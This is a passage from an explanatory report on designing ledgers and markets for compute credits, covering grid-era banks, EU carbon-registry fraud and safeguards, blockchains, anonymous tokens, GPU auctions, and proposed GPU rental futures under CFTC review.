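In the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to link computers at different organisations into "grids" designed banks to keep such accounts. Barmouta and Buyya's *GridBank* describes one from 2002 that gives each account an available balance and a locked one. Before a job starts, the user's software asks the bank for a digital cheque made out to one provider, and the bank moves the cheque's amount into the locked balance. After the job, the provider multiplies the measured use by the agreed rates, signs the calculation and redeems the cheque. The bank stores the usage record with the transfer as evidence for the charge.

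GridBank also allows payment in small steps through a hash chain. The user picks a random number, hashes it 100 times and gives the provider the final result. After each minute of computing, the user reveals the previous value in the chain. The provider hashes that value once and checks that the result matches the value it already has, without contacting the bank. If there is a dispute after 37 minutes, the provider can prove that the user owes for 37 minutes but no more.

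GridBank stores balances as single-precision floating-point numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits and would cause errors in a large system. At a balance of 100 million, the next lower number the format can store is 8 less, so subtracting one credit would leave the balance unchanged, and the user could run any number of one-credit jobs without being charged. A ledger should store credits as integers to avoid this.

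GridBank's administrators can cancel transfers, which makes mistakes easy to reverse but also lets a dishonest administrator take back a genuine payment. Users have some protection if they keep their own records. In Buyya's 2002 thesis, *Economic-based Distributed Resource Management and Scheduling for Grid Computing*, the program that submits a user's jobs also records what each job used, so the user can check the charges.

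Sweden's SweGrid, which linked clusters at several computing centres, used a similar system. A national committee granted time to research projects, and a shared bank recorded it. Before running a job, a centre asked the bank for a hold on the project's credits. The hold expired after a set time, so a crashed job couldn't lock up credits indefinitely. When a project ran out of credits, each centre could choose to refuse its jobs or run them at low priority. Running them helps scientists with a deadline but would defeat a legal cap.

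### Four designs

In GridBank and SweGrid, a trusted bank keeps the accounts. An issuer could also link several registries, share one ledger among many computers, or hand out tokens that work like cash.

| Design | Who can cheat | Speed | Privacy | Reversing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The keeper, or a thief with a holder's login | Under a second, unless the rules add a delay | The keeper sees everything | The keeper adds a correcting entry |
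| Linked registries | Any of the keepers, or a thief who gets into the weakest registry | Slower, because two registries have to agree | Each keeper sees its own holders | Every registry the credits passed through has to cooperate |
| Shared blockchain | A large enough group of the computers that approve entries | Seconds to about an hour | On a public chain, everyone sees every transfer, but under account numbers | The recipient sends the credits back, or most participants agree to override the record |
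| Bearer tokens | The issuer, by creating extra tokens, or a holder who copies one | Under a second if the issuer is online | With blind signatures, the issuer can't tell who is spending | Usually impossible without the recipient's help |

The EU has tried the first two designs in its carbon market, where criminals tested them thoroughly.

### Fraud in the EU carbon market

Until 2012, each of the 30 countries in the EU carbon market kept its own registry, and a central log recorded transfers between them. *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (Sartor, 2011) describes how thieves got into these registries. In January 2010, a few German account holders gave away their login details in reply to a fake email. That November, thieves took 1.6 million allowances from the Romanian account of the cement company Holcim and quickly resold them.

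In January 2011 attackers hit the carbon registries of Austria, Romania, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy. According to Mongabay (2011), 475,000 allowances worth about €7 million left the Czech registry for an account in Poland, then moved to Estonia and Liechtenstein before disappearing. EurActiv's *Great carbon theft may have netted €28m of permits* reported that two million allowances may have been stolen in total.

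On 19 January the European Commission stopped nearly all transfers, though companies could still receive their allocations and surrender allowances for their emissions, according to the Commission's *Update on transitional measure* (2011). The EU had approved minimum security standards the previous April, but only half of the 27 member states' registries had implemented them. Because allowances could move freely between countries, a company whose account was in a secure registry could still buy allowances stolen from a less secure one.

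Every allowance had a serial number, so in principle investigators could trace the stolen ones. But the Commission said it had no mandate to publish a list of the stolen allowances, and traders didn't know which ones were safe to buy. ICIS Heren reported that someone who bought stolen allowances in good faith faced more legal risk in Britain than in Germany. The Czech power company CEZ (2011) expected the registry's operator to return its stolen allowances, and another victim threatened to sue the operator.

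Tax fraud cost far more than the thefts and needed no break-in. Suppose a fraudster buys 100,000 allowances from another EU country for €1.4 million, free of value-added tax (VAT). He resells them at home for the same price plus 20% VAT and disappears with the €280,000 in tax. The buyer, an honest business, then claims a refund of that tax from the state. Governments lost more than €5 billion this way, according to Carbon Pulse. Every transfer in the registries was genuine, so a more secure ledger wouldn't have helped. The EU's remedy was to make the buyer responsible for the tax instead of the seller. Compute credits would attract the same fraud if people could trade them across borders under the old tax rules.

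In March 2010 traders discovered that the Hungarian government had resold carbon offsets that a company had already surrendered. Hungary said it had told the buyer that nobody could use them again in the EU, but the offsets returned to the EU market anyway. This scandal was the smallest, but it would have been the most dangerous for a cap, because a reused permit covers two tonnes of emissions or two units of computation, while a stolen one still covers only one. The EU now moves surrendered offsets into a retirement account and forbids their resale.

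### Safeguards in the single registry

A single registry run by the European Commission has since replaced the national ones. One representative of the account holder must start a transfer and another must approve it through a separate channel (EUR-Lex, 2023). Holders can waive the second approval for transfers to a list of trusted accounts. Those transfers go through immediately between 10:00 and 16:00 on working days.

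A transfer to any other account waits until noon on the next working day, or the day after that if the holder submits it after noon. The registry notifies all the account's representatives, who can stop the transfer until two hours before it takes effect. If a thief who has stolen both logins submits a transfer at 11:00 on Monday, the company has until 10:00 on Tuesday to stop it. Adding his account to the trusted list first wouldn't help, because that takes four working days, according to the Swedish Energy Agency's *The Trusted account list*.

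If nobody notices in time, the authorities can freeze the allowances for up to four weeks. Once a transfer is final, the registry won't reverse it, and a buyer who acted in good faith owns the allowances. The victim can still sue for damages, and a court can order a new transfer. This puts the loss on the victim, but buyers don't have to investigate where each allowance came from. In July 2015, the European Court of Auditors still wanted better protection for the market.

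The EU can correct a mistaken emissions figure without taking allowances back out of retirement. Each October the registry calculates, for every company,

balance = all allowances surrendered − all verified emissions,

adding up the years so far and carrying over the balance from the previous trading period. A compute ledger could copy this. If the laboratory retired 540 credits and an auditor later found that the job had used only 520, the keeper would correct the reading. The laboratory would then have a surplus of 20 and could retire 20 fewer for its next job. The registry also blocks the account of a company that has no verified figure by the deadline, so a company can't avoid surrendering allowances simply by failing to report.

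Compute credits would need different delays. A job can't wait until noon tomorrow, so holds should take effect at once with operators that the issuer has approved, while sales to unfamiliar accounts wait. Delaying sales would not stop a thief who uses the credits himself. Stolen carbon allowances stay in the registry, but machine time is gone once somebody has used a stolen capacity claim to run a job. Demand for stolen access already exists. Willison (2026) describes resellers, mostly in China, who offer cheap access to AI models by pooling keys from abused free trials and sometimes paying with stolen credit cards. A daily spending limit that only two representatives together could raise would at least reduce the loss.

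### What a blockchain adds

On a blockchain, many computers keep copies of the ledger and agree on the order of new entries, which they add in batches called blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. The agreed order lets the computers reject a second transfer of the same credit. No single keeper can alter a balance, so a blockchain could appeal to countries that don't trust one another's registries.

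The computers that maintain a blockchain can't check what happened inside a data centre. If an operator delivers 250 GPU-hours but signs a reading of 310, they will verify the signature, agree on when the entry arrived and permanently store the false number. A blockchain is also slow for small payments. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and cautious recipients wait for six blocks. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, calls a blockchain transaction for every request to an AI model "prohibitively slow, expensive". A private blockchain run by a few dozen known organisations can confirm entries in seconds, but its users have to trust that those organisations won't collude.

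Reversing a theft takes political agreement. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in an investment program on the Ethereum blockchain and took about 3.6 million units of its currency. Most participants adopted new software that moved the money back. Others refused and kept using the old record, which survives as a separate currency. If a ledger of compute permits split in the same way, there would be two sets of permits, and a government would have to say which was valid.

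### Append-only public logs

An issuer can get much of the benefit of a blockchain by letting one keeper run the ledger and publish evidence that it hasn't changed past entries. The keeper hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry would change this final hash, which the keeper signs and publishes regularly, say, every minute.

The laboratory can check that the log includes its retirement without seeing anyone else's entries. In a log of a million entries, it needs only 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, to recalculate the published hash. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

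A dishonest keeper could still show the laboratory one version of the log and the regulator another. Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the hashes they receive and signing only one hash per minute. The public part of the log can contain only hashes, as long as each entry includes a random number so that a competitor can't identify the entry by hashing guesses.

A log preserves evidence of cheating but does not prevent it. If the keeper creates 50 credits for a friend, an auditor still has to read the entries and someone must have the power to punish the keeper. Where a court or regulator has that power, a central registry with a public log seems the best choice for permits. It is fast, and the keeper can correct mistakes by adding new entries without changing the old ones.

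### Blind signatures

All these ledgers let somebody see who is spending. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed a way for a bank to issue digital money that it couldn't later recognise. The holder picks a serial number and disguises it, the bank signs the disguised number, and the holder removes the disguise. The holder then has a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen.

In a toy version of the method, all arithmetic uses the remainders left after dividing by 33. The public key is 3 and the bank's secret key is 7. The holder picks the serial number 5 and the disguise 2, and calculates 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The bank signs by raising this remainder to the power of its secret key, and 7<sup>7</sup> leaves 28. The holder divides by the disguise, 2, and gets 14.

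To check the signature, anyone can raise it to the power of the public key. 14<sup>3</sup> is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the serial number, when divided by 33. The bank has seen only 7 and 28, so when somebody spends the token with the numbers 5 and 14, the bank can't tell whose token it was. It records the serial number and refuses the token if somebody tries to spend it again. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and hash the serial number first.

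Because the bank can't see what it is signing, each key has to stand for a fixed value. The teacher's 500 GPU-hours could come as six tokens worth 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 4. No combination of these adds up to the 310 the laboratory needs for its job, so it would have to ask for change, and doing that in the ordinary way could reveal who it was.

### Partial spending and refunds

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) solves the problem of giving change. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, and has not been adopted as a standard. The laboratory's 1,000 credits would work as follows.

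The laboratory's software picks a secret random number, called a nullifier, and sends a disguised version of it to the issuer. The issuer signs the disguised number together with the amount, 1,000. The resulting token is 192 bytes.

To place the hold, the laboratory reveals the nullifier and the amount, 600 credits. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the issuer signed a token with this nullifier and that the token holds at least 600 credits. The proof doesn't reveal the exact balance. The issuer checks that the nullifier isn't on its list of used ones and adds it in the same step, so two simultaneous attempts to use the token can't both succeed.

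When the job ends, the issuer signs a new token with a fresh nullifier that it can't see. If the old token held *c* credits, the hold was *s* and the refund is *t*, the new token holds

*c* − *s* + *t* = 1,000 − 600 + 60 = 460.

The issuer learns that somebody used 540 credits. It doesn't learn who, or that 460 are left.

The draft suits short requests better than long jobs. The old token stops working as soon as the laboratory places the hold, and the new one arrives only with the refund. During a 38-hour job, the laboratory couldn't spend the 400 credits that weren't on hold unless it had kept them in a separate token. If the connection drops before the refund arrives and the issuer hasn't saved it, the laboratory loses all 460 credits. The draft therefore requires issuers to let holders collect the refund later.

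Selling only 100 credits from a larger token is also awkward. A holder can transfer a whole token, which the buyer immediately exchanges for a new one so that the seller can't use the original. But the draft has no step for splitting a token in two, so the laboratory would have to spend 100 credits and ask the issuer to create a token of 100 for the buyer.

In the basic version, only the issuer can check a token, so an independent operator would have to contact the issuer before every job. Schlesinger and Katz's working version of 16 February 2026 added a variant whose proofs anyone can check. Somebody still has to keep a shared list of used nullifiers, or a holder could spend the same token with two operators. The list grows by 32 bytes for each token spent, or 32 gigabytes per billion. Giving tokens an expiry date lets the issuer delete old entries.

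The privacy has limits too. The issuer still sees the amount, the time and the internet address the request came from. Each token also carries a label that stays the same after refunds, so an issuer that secretly gave every holder a different label could follow all their spending. A large quantum computer could forge tokens, though it couldn't reveal who had spent the old ones.

Holders also have to trust the issuer not to create extra tokens, because there are no account balances to add up. If the issuer publishes every amount it issues and every amount it accepts, less refunds, holders can check that the total accepted never exceeds the total issued. An excess would prove that false credits were in use, but only after somebody had spent them.

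### Anonymous credits for AI models

Crapis and Buterin, writing in February 2026, designed their credits for people who want to send private questions to an AI model. A user puts a deposit into a program on a blockchain once, then makes thousands of requests without further blockchain transactions. Each request uses a numbered ticket and sets aside the most it could cost. The server returns the unused part as a signed refund. With ticket *i*, counting from zero, the user proves in zero knowledge that

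(*i* + 1) × *C*<sub>max</sub> ≤ *D* + *R*,

where *C*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum cost of a request, *D* the deposit and *R* the refunds so far. Suppose the deposit is $100, the maximum is $1 and each request really costs 20 cents. After 496 requests, 80 cents are left, and the user has to stop because the next request might cost a dollar.

The scheme punishes anyone who uses a ticket twice. The user's secret key *k* and the ticket number determine a straight line,

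*y* = *k* + *ax*,

in which *a* is a hash of the key and the ticket number. For each request, *x* is a hash of the message, and the user has to reveal *x* and *y*. One point doesn't reveal the line. If the user sends two different messages with the same ticket, the server has two points and can calculate the key. With points (2, 13) and (5, 22), for example, the slope is 3 and the key is 13 − 6 = 7. Whoever has the key can take the deposit. The server can also destroy a second deposit if a user breaks its rules, but it can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations.

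Engineers who replied to the proposal *ZK API Usage Credits* pointed out that a server could pay refunds that are too small, and that an anonymous user couldn't complain without giving up their anonymity. They also noted that the length and timing of answers could help the server recognise a regular user. One engineer suggested fixed prices for a few sizes of request, which would remove the need for refunds but cost users an estimated 20 to 40% more. Another reply noted that the deposit is public, so anyone can see that its owner intends to use a private AI service. Others doubted that many customers would want the system, since the questions people ask may identify them anyway.

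### Anonymous holders and legal limits

Anonymous spending is compatible with a cap on total computation, because the issuer sees each amount and can add them up, but it conflicts with a cap on each person or company. Suppose nobody may use more than 1,000 GPU-hours a month. The issuer checks identities when it issues tokens, so it can refuse to give anyone more than that. But if holders can sell their tokens, one buyer could collect the shares of 100 people and use 100,000 GPU-hours, and the operators would see only what looked like unrelated jobs.

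Numbered tickets can solve part of this problem. Each person could register one secret key and receive the right to use 20 tickets a month, each worth 50 GPU-hours. Anyone who wanted a 21st would have to reuse a number, which would reveal their key. This would limit each key to 1,000 GPU-hours a month without showing the issuer a running total. People could still lend or sell their keys, but a deposit like Crapis and Buterin's would make that risky, because the borrower could take it.

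The method doesn't work for a company with many subsidiaries, because anonymity hides which keys belong to the same group. Large users would therefore need named accounts, with anonymous tokens only for small jobs. If a company divided a large training run into thousands of small anonymous jobs, the operator could probably still detect it from the traffic between the chips. The operator would find it much harder to notice a company that spread its customers' questions over thousands of tokens.

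## Exchanging credits: auctions, spot prices, resale and futures

A laboratory that wants to sell 100 credits has to find a buyer and agree on a price before a ledger can record the sale. Universities and computer companies have been trying ways to price computer time since the 1960s.

### An auction for one computer

*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes how users of Harvard University's PDP-1 computer bid for time in an artificial currency called yen. Each user had an allotment of yen, larger for more important projects, and bid for hours on a public schedule. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and the loser could use the yen to bid for another time. The winner got the yen back once the reserved time had passed.

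Suppose a professor has 60 yen and a student has 20, and an hour costs 15 yen in the afternoon and 2 yen at night. The professor can reserve four afternoon hours. The student can reserve only one, or ten hours at night. Once they have spent their yen, neither can reserve more until some come back.

Under a monthly budget, users tend to save credits early in the month and rush to spend them at the end. Sutherland reports that the auction avoided these swings. Users could not accumulate yen, because an allotment limited how much each user could have reserved at one time. But unlike the karma scheme described earlier, the auction did not reward users for leaving a busy hour to someone else.

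### Google's internal market

Google tried an auction on a much larger scale. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely et al., 2009) describes an experimental market in which the company's engineering teams bid for long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk space in its data centres.

The teams submitted their bids once, and software then simulated a "clock auction". The software started with a price for each resource in each cluster of machines and calculated what every team would want at those prices. If teams wanted more of a resource than was available, it raised that resource's price and repeated the calculation until demand no longer exceeded supply. Everyone paid the same price for the same resource. Google set higher starting prices in busy clusters to steer teams towards less busy ones.

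Suppose a team needs 1,000 processor cores and runs its program in a busy cluster, where a core costs 4 units. A core in a quiet cluster costs 3, but moving the program would take engineering work worth 1,500 units. The team stays, because staying costs 4,000 units and moving would cost 4,500. If the price in the busy cluster rises to 5, staying would cost 5,000, so the team moves.

Some of Google's teams moved to less crowded clusters. Others paid large premiums to stay, which Stokely and colleagues took as a sign that moving would have been expensive for them. These results were preliminary and came from a single company. Managers there set each team's budget, so a team with a generous budget could outbid one with more valuable work.

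### Amazon's spot prices and resale market

In December 2009 Amazon began selling its spare cloud capacity at a changing "spot" price. Customers stated the most they would pay and kept a machine as long as the spot price stayed below that figure. Amazon published the price but didn't disclose its method for setting it.

In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing* (2011), Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues analysed Amazon's price records and concluded that customers' bids usually didn't determine the spot price, although many people assumed they did. Amazon seemed to draw prices at random from a narrow range, using a hidden minimum price that kept changing. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of prices, without access to Amazon's system. If they were right, the spot price mostly reflected Amazon's software rather than scarcity.

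In late 2017, Amazon began adjusting spot prices gradually, following longer-term trends in supply and demand. Customers no longer have to bid, but they also can't keep a machine through a shortage by offering more. When Amazon needs a machine back, it gives two minutes' notice.

Amazon has also run a resale market since 2012. Customers who have committed to a type of machine for one or three years, in return for a lower price, can sell the remaining months. The seller sets the price and Amazon keeps 12% of it. For example, a company that paid $12,000 in advance for a year and sells the last five months for $4,500 receives $3,960 from the sale.

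Resale is easy to arrange here because Amazon keeps the accounts, runs the machines and honours the commitment whoever holds it. However, many of these commitments are just discounts, and guarantee a machine only if the customer chose a particular group of data centres when buying. A buyer of second-hand compute credits would likewise need to know whether the operator had reserved a machine or only promised a price.

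### Why GPU-hours are poor substitutes

Carbon allowances are interchangeable because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, whereas a GPU-hour is useful only if it suits the buyer's job.

| Feature | Why two GPU-hours can differ |
|---|---|
| Date | An hour tonight is no use for data that arrive next week |
| Duration | A job spread over 168 separate hours has to save its work and reload it 167 times |
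| Location | The law may require a hospital's records to stay in the country |
| Network | In a good H100 cluster, each chip can send 50 gigabytes a second to other machines; eight chips sharing one ordinary 100-gigabit link get about 1.6 each |
| Chip model | A language model that takes up 100 gigabytes fits on one H200 but not on one H100 |
| Reliability | An operator may take a spot machine back at two minutes' notice |

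Even chips of the same model differ in speed. Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five large American computing centres. Performance varied among nominally identical chips in the same centre by 8% on average and by as much as 22%. The slowest took up to one and a half times as long as the typical chip. Small manufacturing differences affect how much power a chip needs, and so how soon it reaches the limit at which it slows down.

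The slow chips matter most to buyers who need many chips at once for a training run, because the chips work in step and must wait for the slowest. If one chip in 100 took 50% longer than the rest, a random group of 64 would have a 47% chance of including at least one slow chip, which would make the whole job take 50% longer. A seller of clusters would therefore have to test the chips and replace the slow ones, though a seller of single GPU-hours could ignore the problem.

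### An auction for 64 linked chips

Suppose an operator has one cluster of 64 linked H100s to rent out next week. Laboratory A needs all 64 for seven unbroken days, or 10,752 GPU-hours, and has no use for anything less. Four other customers want parts of the week.

| Bidder | Chips | Days | Bid | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | Monday to Sunday | $21,500 | $2.00 |
| B | 64 | Monday to Wednesday | $11,000 | $2.39 |
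| C | 64 | Thursday to Sunday | $9,500 | $1.55 |
| D | 32 | Thursday and Friday | $4,000 | $2.60 |
| E | 32 | Thursday to Sunday | $5,000 | $1.63 |

If the operator sold each day separately, A might win Thursday to Sunday, lose the first three days to B, and have to pay for four days it couldn't use. Auction specialists call this the exposure problem. A cautious bidder would stay away, and the operator would earn at most $20,500, from B and C.

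In a combinatorial auction, each bidder names a package and pays only if it gets the whole package. A computer looks for the set of compatible bids with the highest total. Suppose A alone offers $21,500, B and C together offer $20,500, and B, D and E together offer $20,000. A wins, even though B and D offered more per hour.

If the operator charged A its full bid, bidders would bid less than the time was worth to them. Under the Vickrey rule, a winner instead pays the value that the other bidders lose because it won. Without A, the best combination would have been worth $20,500, so A pays that amount. A's bid affects whether it wins but not the price, so A has no reason to understate the time's value.

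When several bidders win, the rule can leave the operator with less than a losing bidder offered. If C had bid $11,000, B and C would have won with a combined $22,000. Each would have paid A's bid of $21,500 minus the other winner's $11,000, or $10,500, so the operator would have received $21,000. Some auctions avoid this by raising the winners' payments until no losing bid would have brought in more, which here means $10,750 each. Bidders then again have some reason to bid less than the capacity is worth to them.

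In July 2025, Auctionomics and OneChronos announced plans to bring this type of auction to GPU time. Auctionomics was co-founded by Paul Milgrom, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on auctions, and OneChronos already runs combinatorial auctions for trading shares. Their problem would be harder than the example, because the number of possible packages grows very quickly with the number of lots, reaching about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 separate lots. Good software can often find the best combination without checking every package, but an exact answer may take too long in the worst cases.

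A seller can also put the packages together in advance. In 2023 Amazon began selling blocks of linked GPUs for fixed dates, at first for up to 14 days and 512 chips. Laboratory A could buy seven days at the posted price. This is much easier for the customer, but Amazon has to guess which packages people will want.

*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a market in AI inference, expects dealers to come before auctions. A dealer would buy capacity from several AI companies and quote customers a single take-it-or-leave-it price. Auctions would follow once there was enough business to attract bidders, and an exchange would come last. A dealer who could not insure against price changes would offer only short, narrow contracts. Financial companies have been trying to list contracts that provide this insurance, while most GPU rental prices are still private.

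### Futures on GPU rents

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group, the exchange company that lists crude oil and corn futures, wants to offer futures on the rental price of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the B200. *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (CME Group, 2026) gives the terms. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip rented for an average month. At $2 an hour, a contract is worth $1,460. The price moves in steps of one cent per hour, or $7.30 per contract.

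Traders could buy or sell contracts for any of the next 36 months. Exchange members would pay a trading fee of $3.65 per contract (half a cent per GPU-hour), and other customers would pay $5.50. A small additional fee would apply at settlement.

The contracts settle in cash, not chip time. At the end of the month, the losing side pays the difference between the agreed price and an index of actual rents. The data company Silicon Data publishes one index for each of the two chips. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the indices track the hourly rents that "neoclouds" charge customers who make no long commitment. Neoclouds are specialist GPU companies, unlike giants such as Amazon and Microsoft.

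*Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) explains that an operator could sell futures to lock in its income, and an AI developer could buy them to cap its costs. At present, two companies may pay very different rates for the same capacity without knowing it. A public futures price would also show what traders expect chips to rent for next year.

Those expectations would have little to tie them to today's price, because nobody can store an H100-hour. If wheat for delivery in March costs much more than wheat today, a trader can buy now, store the grain and deliver it in March, which keeps the two prices close. By contrast, the March price of an H100-hour could move far from today's rent if traders changed their minds about new chips or the demand for AI. Xing lists the rapid turnover of chips among the obstacles to GPU futures, along with the difficulty of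 standardisation and Nvidia's large market share.

Several other exchanges are planning rivals to CME's contracts. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) cites a plan by the large exchange company ICE and a firm called Ornn. Chmiel's *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026) reports that the exchange Architect is also developing a contract. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) reports that Nodal Exchange and the data company Compute Desk announced a third rival on 3 September 2026.

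These contracts use different benchmark indices, so a trader who bought on one exchange and sold on another could still lose money if those indices moved apart. Competition might show which index best matches what customers pay, but it would also split trading among the contracts, and thinly traded contracts are harder to exit at a fair price.

Silicon Data also has a unit for comparing chips, equal to one H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic for one hour. CME's final contracts follow each chip separately, so they need no conversion. In China, DataCanvas already bills customers by a "degree of compute", which is 312 teraFLOP/s for one hour. An hour on an H100 equals about 3.2 degrees.

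### The regulator's review

CME Group (2026) announced on 11 August that trading would start on 5 October if the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, allowed it. An exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a new contract or certify for itself that the contract complies with the law. Either way, the contract must be "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

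On 19 August the CFTC issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardised or widely enough traded to support a futures market. Companies agree most large deals in private, so few prices are public. The biggest suppliers may also be able to influence those prices. One of the CFTC's questions is whether it should allow contracts that settle on data it can't check.

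The agency also thought futures could spread information about the AI economy and let companies insure themselves against changes in a major cost. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended improving the financial market for compute so that startups and academics could get access to compute. Futures would help them budget, but wouldn't make the chips cheaper on average.

*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the CFTC's long review when Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, already offered a similar product. The comparison is awkward for the CFTC because an unreliable index is a problem for both products, but it could equally be a reason to examine Kalshi's more closely.

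CME missed its October date, and Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that approval would not come in time. The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" and the unfinished consultation (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). Comments closed on 20 October, and Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, counted more than 100 responses. On 23 October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026).

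In mid-November, after the extended review period had ended, CME Group still said the contracts would launch "later this year", pending regulatory review. Trading appears not to have started by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well the contracts work.

The consultation drew a response from the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group linked to a trading platform that specialises in "perpetual" futures. A perpetual contract never expires. Buyers regularly pay sellers if its price is above the index, and sellers pay buyers if it is below. These payments pull the contract's price towards the index. The group wants the CFTC to allow both perpetual and dated contracts, on the price of inference tokens as well as GPU rents. With a perpetual contract, a company with a continuing need for chips would not have to buy a new contract every month, but it would face regular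 payments that it couldn't predict. Dated contracts are better suited to a project with a known schedule.

### What a hedge pays for

Suppose a startup plans to rent 100 H100s for 30 days in March, or 72,000 GPU-hours. It has budgeted $2 an hour, or $144,000. It buys 99 futures at $2, which cover 72,270 hours. For each hour it hedges, it will end up paying

*F* + (*S* − *I*),

where *F* is the agreed futures price, *S* the rent its own supplier charges and *I* the index at settlement. If the supplier's rent matches the index, the startup pays *F* whatever happens to the market. The table leaves out fees.

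| What happens by March | Rent | Gain or loss on futures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index and supplier both at $2.60 | $187,200 | +$43,400 | $143,800 |
| Index and supplier both at $1.50 | $108,000 | −$36,100 | $144,100 |
| Index at $2.60, supplier at $2.90 | $208,800 | +$43,400 | $165,400 |
| Index at $2.60, no chips available | – | +$43,400 | No computation |

The third row is an example of basis risk, the risk that the index and the supplier's price move differently. This risk could be large for companies that rent from Amazon or Microsoft, whose prices CME's indices leave out, or that have long private contracts. In the second row, the startup might have to pay $36,100 in January and February, before it saves anything on its rent, because a futures exchange collects losses every day.

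In the last row, the startup has some money but nowhere to run its job. A cash-settled future can't help with a physical shortage, because the seller may be a bank or a trading firm that owns no chips. To get a machine, the startup needs a reservation with an operator. It also needs a permit if the law caps computation, since a future on rents gives no legal right to compute.

### Permits, machines and price insurance

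A mature system would therefore have three markets:

| Market | What the buyer gets | Who has to honour it |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Legal permission to compute | The regulator |
| Capacity claims | Time on a machine | A named operator |
| Futures on rents | Cash if rents rise | The other traders, through the exchange's clearing house |

If operators retire the permits, as suggested earlier, a customer may see only one price that covers both the machine and the permit. The two parts can still move in opposite directions. Suppose GPU-hours rent for $2 and permits cost nothing because the cap is generous. When the government tightens the cap, fewer chips are allowed to run, so customers bid the full price of an hour up to $2.60. But operators have chips they can't use and compete for the customers who have permits, so rents fall to $1.60 and permits rise to $1.

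The startup that bought futures at $2 would now pay $2.60 an hour and lose another 40 cents on its futures, for a total of $3, so the hedge would have left it worse off. It would need a separate future on permits. Europe's carbon market already has futures that deliver actual allowances into the buyer's account, which is much simpler than delivering a cluster of chips.

The permit market is the easiest of the three to build because all permits of the same type and date are identical. A market in capacity claims needs either auctions where buyers can bid on packages or operators who sell ready-made blocks. A futures market needs a trustworthy index, which depends on an active market in capacity.

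### Concentrated supply

A large operator can raise rents by leaving some of its chips idle. The price increase applies to all the chips it still rents out, so whether this pays depends on its market share. If demand falls by *e* per cent when the price rises by 1%, holding back a few chips raises an operator's revenue when

market share > *e*.

Suppose there are 100,000 chips renting at $2 an hour, and *e* is 0.5. An operator with 60,000 chips withdraws 6,000 of them. Supply falls by 6% and the rent rises by 12%, to $2.24. The operator now earns $120,960 an hour from 54,000 chips instead of $120,000 from 60,000, and uses less electricity. If an operator with 10,000 chips withdrew a tenth of them, it would lose about 8% of its revenue.

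Electricity regulators face the same problem, and some require large generators to offer all their available capacity. A compute regulator could do the same, though it would need the independent meters described earlier to check that chips reported as under repair were really broken. Long-term contracts also make withholding less profitable. If the operator had already rented out 50,000 of its chips at a fixed $2, withdrawing 6,000 of the other 10,000 would more than halve its income from those 10,000.

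In a permit market, a rich AI company could buy permits to keep them from its rivals. Several north-eastern US states run a carbon market in which no bidder can buy more than 25% of the allowances in one auction. Compute permits would need a similar auction limit and also a limit on total holdings, because a company could otherwise buy a quarter of the permits at each auction and the rest from other holders. The holdings limit would have to apply to a whole corporate group.

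### Hoarding

Hoarding can happen without any plan to raise prices. Xing describes how companies hoarded GPUs during the 2023 shortage. Each company that fears a shortage reserves more than it needs, which makes the shortage worse.

One remedy is to cancel reservations that the holder doesn't use. Airports do this with take-off and landing slots, which airlines usually have to use at least 80% of the time to keep. But a company could get around such a rule by running pointless jobs on its reserved chips, as airlines have done by flying nearly empty planes.

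A gentler rule is "use it or sell it". If the laboratory hasn't started its job by a deadline, the operator rents the chips to someone else and gives the laboratory most of the money, so the laboratory loses nothing by admitting it doesn't need them. European electricity markets have used this rule for transmission capacity between countries. It works less well for permits, because a holder who leaves a permit unused may be saving it for later, which may be harmless or even welcome under a cap. A short expiry date is a better defence for permits.

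### Manipulating an index

Cash settlement lets an operator profit from an index without renting out more chips. The CFTC is particularly concerned about indices that use posted prices, because the operators who post them could also trade the futures. An operator could influence the index by changing its advertised rate, or by moving its business to or away from a platform that supplies the index with data.

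Suppose an index is the average of the prices that ten operators advertise, and the contract settles on the index's value on a single day. One operator buys 10,000 contracts, then raises its advertised price by 50 cents on that day. The index rises by 5 cents and the operator makes $365,000 on the contracts. If it normally rents out 100 chips at $2 an hour each and every customer leaves for the day, it loses $4,800 in rental income.

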